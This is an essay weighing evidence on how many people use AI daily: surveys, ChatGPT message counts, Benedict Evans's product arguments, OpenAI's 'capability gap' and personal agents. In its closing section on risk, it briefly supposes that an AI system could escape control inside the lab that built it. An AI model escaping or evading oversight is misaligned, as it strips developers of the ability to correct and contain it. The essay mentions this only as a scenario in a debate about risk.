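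At work, there are still many more people who have tried AI than who rely on it. Epoch AI cites Gallup polling in which the share of people who used AI a few times a week or more rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in June 2025. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026, close to the share who had used it at least a few times a week a year earlier. But 53% used it at least a few times a year, so only about three in ten of those who used AI at work did so daily.

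Pew's surveys are an exception to the general growth, showing very little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often Americans said they interacted with AI. Epoch AI found this surprising and wasn't sure how much weight to give it, particularly because Gallup found growth. The Pew series also stops before most of the growth in the Reuters Institute surveys.

One survey from 2026 points to a decline. *Has the AI novelty worn off?* (Nield, 2026) covers a poll by Future, the publisher of TechRadar, under a headline about a 31% fall in heavy daily use over a year. In the article's second headline, 31% is the share of people who are giving up AI for human interaction. Those are different findings, and it would be a coincidence if both produced the same number. Heavy use could also fall even while more people used AI briefly every day. Neither headline gives the starting level of use, so the supposed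 fall could involve many people or very few. The poll is weak evidence against two larger changes in the other direction, though it is a reason to check whether the enthusiasm of 2026 lasts.

### Twenty-six messages a week

Surveys depend on what people remember, but OpenAI can count messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), the study that United Nations University summarised, gives a total of about 18 billion a week, or roughly 26 per weekly user. The recap figures imply that four-fifths of users sent fewer than about 19 a week, so the average is a poor guide to whether most people use ChatGPT daily.

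If a minority of users accounts for the difference, they must be very heavy users. Suppose 80% of users send five messages a week. For the average to be 26, the other 20% must send about 109 each, or roughly 84% of all messages. Even if everyone in the lower group sent the full 19, the heavy users would have to average more than 50.

Irregular use could also explain part of the difference. The study's average covers only people who used ChatGPT in a given week, while the recap added up a whole year. Someone who sends 26 messages in each week they use ChatGPT, but uses it in only 30 weeks, finds it useful but hardly depends on it. They finish the year with 780 messages, and the other 22 weeks don't lower the study's average because it excludes them in those weeks.

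Average use per person was rising. Epoch AI notes that messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025. By November 2025, people who used the ChatGPT app spent 17 minutes a day in it, about 6% more than in March. Daily time in Gemini's app rose about 120%, to 11 minutes. Like the figure of 26 messages, these averages would rise even if only the heaviest users did more. The surveys are better evidence that the habit has spread, because each respondent counts once, however many messages they send.

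## Whether better models or new products bring daily use

Daily use of AI quadrupled in the Reuters Institute's six countries between 2024 and 2026. We can't tell why from this trend alone, because people got more practice, the models improved, and companies rebuilt the products around them at the same time.

Evans's *The AI summer* considers some possible explanations for low use. One is that new habits take time. US retail took more than 20 years to move a fifth of its sales online, and Apple sold just 5.4 million iPhones in the first 12 months. If habit is the main obstacle, people should use a chatbot more in their third year with it than in their first, even if the model stays the same. If the models have been too weak, use should jump when a much better one arrives, especially in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

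Evans put more weight on new products than on better models. He argued that somebody has to build an LLM into a tool, and that ChatGPT's sudden fame hid this because a chatbot looks like a finished product. If he is right, chatbot use should level off however good the models become, and most of the later growth should come from specialised software. He also expects people to use LLMs inside other products without thinking of themselves as using AI. Surveys would miss that growth, so a flat trend in reported use could mean that LLMs had either failed or succeeded completely.

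### OpenAI's "capability gap"

OpenAI agrees that most people use only a small part of what its models can do. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* (2026), its head of product, Fidji Simo, wrote that the company that turned research into products people found undeniably useful would lead the industry. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report aimed at governments, uses "overhang" for the difference between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. It attributes the overhang to a lack of access and a lack of "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to put AI to work. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) instead defines the overhang by the value people get from AI. The definitions differ because someone could try every feature and gain very little.

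OpenAI measured the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem before answering. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a "power user" at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Power users used almost three times as many per message, so they apparently also sent between two and three times as many messages.

This comparison is weak evidence about the people Evans has in mind, because it covers only people who pay for ChatGPT, and about 95% of users don't. Nearly every product also has some customers who use it far more than the median customer does, and the median customer may simply have easier questions. OpenAI has better evidence from its business customers. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search. Some presumably have no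 data to analyse, but it is harder to believe that 12% never need to look anything up.

OpenAI also makes money when people use more AI. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* called OpenAI's warning partly advertising and objected that AI might not be ready for use everywhere.

Evans replied in February 2026 that "capability gap" seemed to be a way to avoid saying that ChatGPT lacked clear product-market fit. OpenAI hoped advertising would let it give free users its newest, most expensive models, and that they would then use ChatGPT more. Evans granted that this might work, but he thought it at least as likely that people with nothing to ask in a given week didn't know what to type into a blank screen, or needed a product other than a chatbot, however good the model.

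Some at OpenAI did talk as if customers were at fault. Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said workers were giving AI tasks that were too small, such as simple searches, or far too big. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* describes both Simo and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as treating users as the bottleneck.

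That seems unfair to Simo, who concedes much of Evans's argument. Simo says that raw intelligence won't be enough, and wants to turn ChatGPT from a chatbot that responds to requests into a "super-assistant" that acts on a person's goals without being prompted. Simo and Evans both think the product has to change, but they disagree about whether one company's general assistant can bring daily use.

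Evans's phrase is also too strong, or at least its accuracy depends on who the intended customers are. By 2026, a third of the public in the six countries used ChatGPT every week. That is a very good fit for a product that helps people look things up and draft text, but a poor fit for the product OpenAI describes, which everybody is supposed to use every day to handle the most important parts of their lives.

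### Mistakes in a table about smartphones

A year earlier, Evans had looked at Deep Research, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The tool searches the web and writes a long report with sources. It seemed made for Evans, who compiles data and makes charts for a living. In *The Deep Research problem*, he checked the sample report OpenAI had published on its product page, which was about smartphones, a market he knows well.

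The sample included a table of smartphone adoption by country, which put Japan at 69% iPhone and 31% Android and cited Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter measures web traffic, which overstates iPhone adoption because iPhone owners use their phones more, and it hadn't shown 69% for over a year. Statista republishes other companies' data. Evans traced Statista's figure to the research firm Kantar, whose numbers were nearly the reverse, at 63% Android and 36% iPhone. A Japanese regulator's survey of phones in use found 53% Android and 47% iPhone.

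Evans thought the tool had failed in two ways. It first had to decide whether "adoption" meant phones sold, phones in use or time spent on them, which takes the kind of judgment LLMs are fairly good at. It then had to copy down the right number, which ordinary software does perfectly and the LLM got wrong. He didn't accept that gradual improvement would help, because if a table contains mistakes and he doesn't know where, he has to check every number, whether 85% or 91% are right.

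This is correct for the percentages he picked, but not in general. Suppose a table has 20 numbers, each with the same chance of being right regardless of the others. At 85% accuracy, the whole table is right about 4% of the time, and at 91% about 15% of the time, so he would have to check it all. At 99% the table is right 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. Reliability rises steeply but gradually, not all at once as Evans assumes. Well before accuracy is perfect, he could check the few numbers that mattered most and trust the rest about as much as he trusts a careful colleague.

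He also said Deep Research was useful for other work. It could cut the time needed for a 20-page report on a subject the writer already knows from a couple of days to a couple of hours, because the writer would catch the errors. The business professor Ethan Mollick was far more enthusiastic in *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research*, published on One Useful Thing. He thought that general-purpose agents still got stuck, but that Deep Research proved an agent built for one kind of task could already be very powerful. Mollick and Evans both preferred specialised tools, though Evans doubted that Deep Research could yet be trusted.

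Evans knew exactly what he wanted from Deep Research, as he had with the elevator operators. His experience is therefore evidence that weak models kept some people away, and he is a clear example of someone a more accurate model could turn into a regular user.

### Why general use might need apps

By May 2026 Evans had a thesis, which he called provisional. He argued that chat is "a terrible UX" (user experience), so general use needs apps, and that the AI labs can't build all of those apps or have their models generate them. He also argued that the models are becoming interchangeable, so they will end up as infrastructure while other companies invent the useful products. He added that these answers might be wrong.

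In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, a reply to an earlier version of the presentation, Philipp Dubach called its framing "fascinating but incomplete" and argued that the evidence already pointed to models becoming commodities. That claim is mainly about who will make money. Even if models become interchangeable, everybody could still use chatbots daily.

The claim that labs can't generate the apps matters more for daily use. If a model can write a small program in five minutes, people could ask for whatever tool they need and throw it away afterwards. Evans answered in *AI, tools and transformation* (September 2026) that the hard part was always seeing the problem and working out how to solve it, not writing the code. A very good divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about clients and cases, not about what the ideal software for reviewing documents would do. Even people who build software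 for a living often miss a problem or solve it wrongly. Many successful software companies came after half a dozen failed attempts at the same thing.

The design firm Big Medium quotes an earlier newsletter in which Evans made a similar point, that users of successful software mostly couldn't have worked out what belonged on each screen. The firm adds that engineers, who already make their own tools, are especially fond of the idea that everyone will soon make their own. The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley agreed with Evans in a 2024 column, *Is anyone actually using generative AI?*, that the problem with chatbots was that they could do just about anything.

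Evans then raises an obstacle he had barely touched in 2024. Someone may have a good idea for handling supplier invoices, but the process might involve 500 people in five departments, three record-keeping systems and four sets of regulations, so one employee with a chatbot can't change it. The company has to decide to change it, then choose and buy a product, which can take 18 months. Small firms can improvise for longer. A company that hires ten graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet, whereas PwC hires 3,000 to 4,000 and needs everyone to follow the same steps. Evans expects AI to let the small firm keep its spreadsheet longer, but he still expects it to need proper software at some point.

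This is the most convincing part of his later argument, but it explains only some of the gap. It explains well why, when a company gives everyone Microsoft's Copilot, a few people use it constantly, more use it a couple of times a week and many hardly use it. It doesn't apply to someone at home, who could plan a holiday with ChatGPT without anybody's permission.

### What British firms report

The UK government's surveys of businesses offer some evidence on these obstacles. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) reports on telephone interviews with 3,503 firms between January and April. Amy Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year.

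Of the firms already using AI, 67% named limited skills, expertise or understanding of use-cases as a barrier, as did 78% of those planning to adopt it. Among firms that weren't using it, 65% mentioned the lack of a clear business case or a proven return. Both answers fit Evans's argument. But the survey combines not knowing how to use AI with not knowing what to use it for, and training could fix the first and leave the second. A firm that reports no business case may have overlooked a good use or looked carefully and found none.

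One result suggests that more firms may find uses for AI with time. Dwelly, a lettings company that is building its own AI software, calculates that the share of firms calling AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year. Few of those firms can have changed what they do in that time, so either the tools improved or the owners saw a use they had missed.

A firm can adopt AI without most of its staff using it every day. In the survey's 2025 round, which Technopolis Group helped to run, 53% of adopters reported constant use, but a firm could truthfully report that if only its marketing team used AI constantly. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, found that about 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, and only a tenth of those used it extensively. Enterprise Nation, a support network for small businesses, surveyed 1,320 small and medium-sized firms in May. Half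 had an AI chat tool, but only 6% used AI every day across the business. Ingham reports that 14% of businesses in the government survey considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

### Programmers and newsletter readers

Evans wrote in February 2025 that the labs had product-market fit only in coding and marketing. In a May 2026 slide titled "ChatGPT, make me a chart of product-market fit", he charted what companies were spending on different kinds of AI, using estimates from his former employer Andreessen Horowitz, and coding came first. Another slide describes the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic as unprecedented. Revenue doesn't measure the number of daily users, but companies rarely keep spending more on a novelty.

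Programmers had several advantages. They make tools for a living, so they could see uses for this one on their own. They can easily catch mistakes by running the code. And companies soon sold them products designed for coding, so they didn't have to copy text in and out of a chat window. Coding therefore shows that daily use follows when a good model and a suitable product reach users who can see what to do with them, but it doesn't show which of these mattered most. Legal work comes right after coding on the spending chart. If that money is going to software made for lawyers, then Evans's lawyer is getting the equivalent of a word processor.

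In the September 2025 poll of Evans's own readers, 79% said they used AI daily, but the poll can't measure use among the public. The respondents had chosen to subscribe to a technology newsletter and then to answer a question about AI, and many of them probably work in the industry or invest in it. Someone with no interest in the subject had almost no chance of being counted, and more replies wouldn't have fixed that. The Reuters Institute's figure for the public that year was 16%.

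Evans's readers had access to much the same chatbots as everybody else. If four-fifths of them used AI every day, as the poll suggests, the models of 2025 were already good enough for daily use by people with the right work or habits, and the chat interface didn't prevent this. That is hard to reconcile with the view that chat is a terrible product for everyone, although some readers may have been using coding tools or other specialised software.

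### Agents that look for the task

Evans's deeper objection in 2024 was that a person has to notice a task before any tool can do it. Companies are now selling agents intended to notice some tasks for the user. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI had just opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots, which compete with Meta's Muse, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request.

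An agent with access to someone's inbox could detect that they spend every Friday afternoon chasing unpaid invoices and offer to take over, much as Evans's imaginary salesman tells customers that they are wasting a day a week. For many personal tasks, users would no longer have to start from a blank screen and work out what to ask for. A better general product could do this without a separate app for invoices. The agent would still have access only to information in the connected accounts, and it couldn't commit five departments to a new way of working.

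There is little evidence so far that people want this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). That is a fast start, equal to nearly 3% of the two countries' population, but people set up an account only once, so the figure doesn't show how often they use Muse.

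Daily active users would be a strange measure of an agent's success, because a good agent might work every night for someone who opens the app only on Sundays. Simo says that ChatGPT doesn't need to be the app where people spend the most time. More informative measures would be how often people accept an agent's suggestions and how many still have their accounts connected after six months.

The use of AI features inside other software is just as hard to measure. To find out whether much of AI use has moved there, as Evans expects, researchers would need software companies' records of how often customers use these features and whether they switch them off.

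### What low use shows about capability

In *The AI summer*, Evans remarked that slow adoption is one reason he thinks "doomers" are naive. Doomers expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. He didn't develop the point, but a reasonable argument supports it. Many frightening scenarios involve AI systems running companies, infrastructure or armies, and organisations hand over that kind of control slowly, after pilots, budget meetings and disappointments. Evans noted that cloud computing had taken on only about a third of big companies' work after 25 years. If AI follows the same course, people will have longer to notice problems and fix them before much depends on it.

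How often people use AI matters for dangers that come from wide dependence on it, such as the gradual loss of human control over an economy run by machines. It matters less for other dangers. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs only one capable model, regardless of how often other people use chatbots. A system could also escape control inside the lab that built it, before the public starts using it.

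Low use is also weak evidence of a limit on what models can do. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a new algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. In December, GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The public had no access to either model, so a survey of daily users would not have recorded these results.

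How much people use chatbots is some evidence of what chatbots can do. If a chatbot could do a lawyer's whole job without error for $20 a month, a great many law firms would have noticed by now. But Evans himself argues that people fail to see what a tool could do for them even when it would work. The more often that happens, the less we can infer about a tool's power from people not using it.

Evans ended the 2024 essay by acknowledging that the AI maximalists might be right and that LLMs might eventually do the work of most existing software by themselves, but "not this year".
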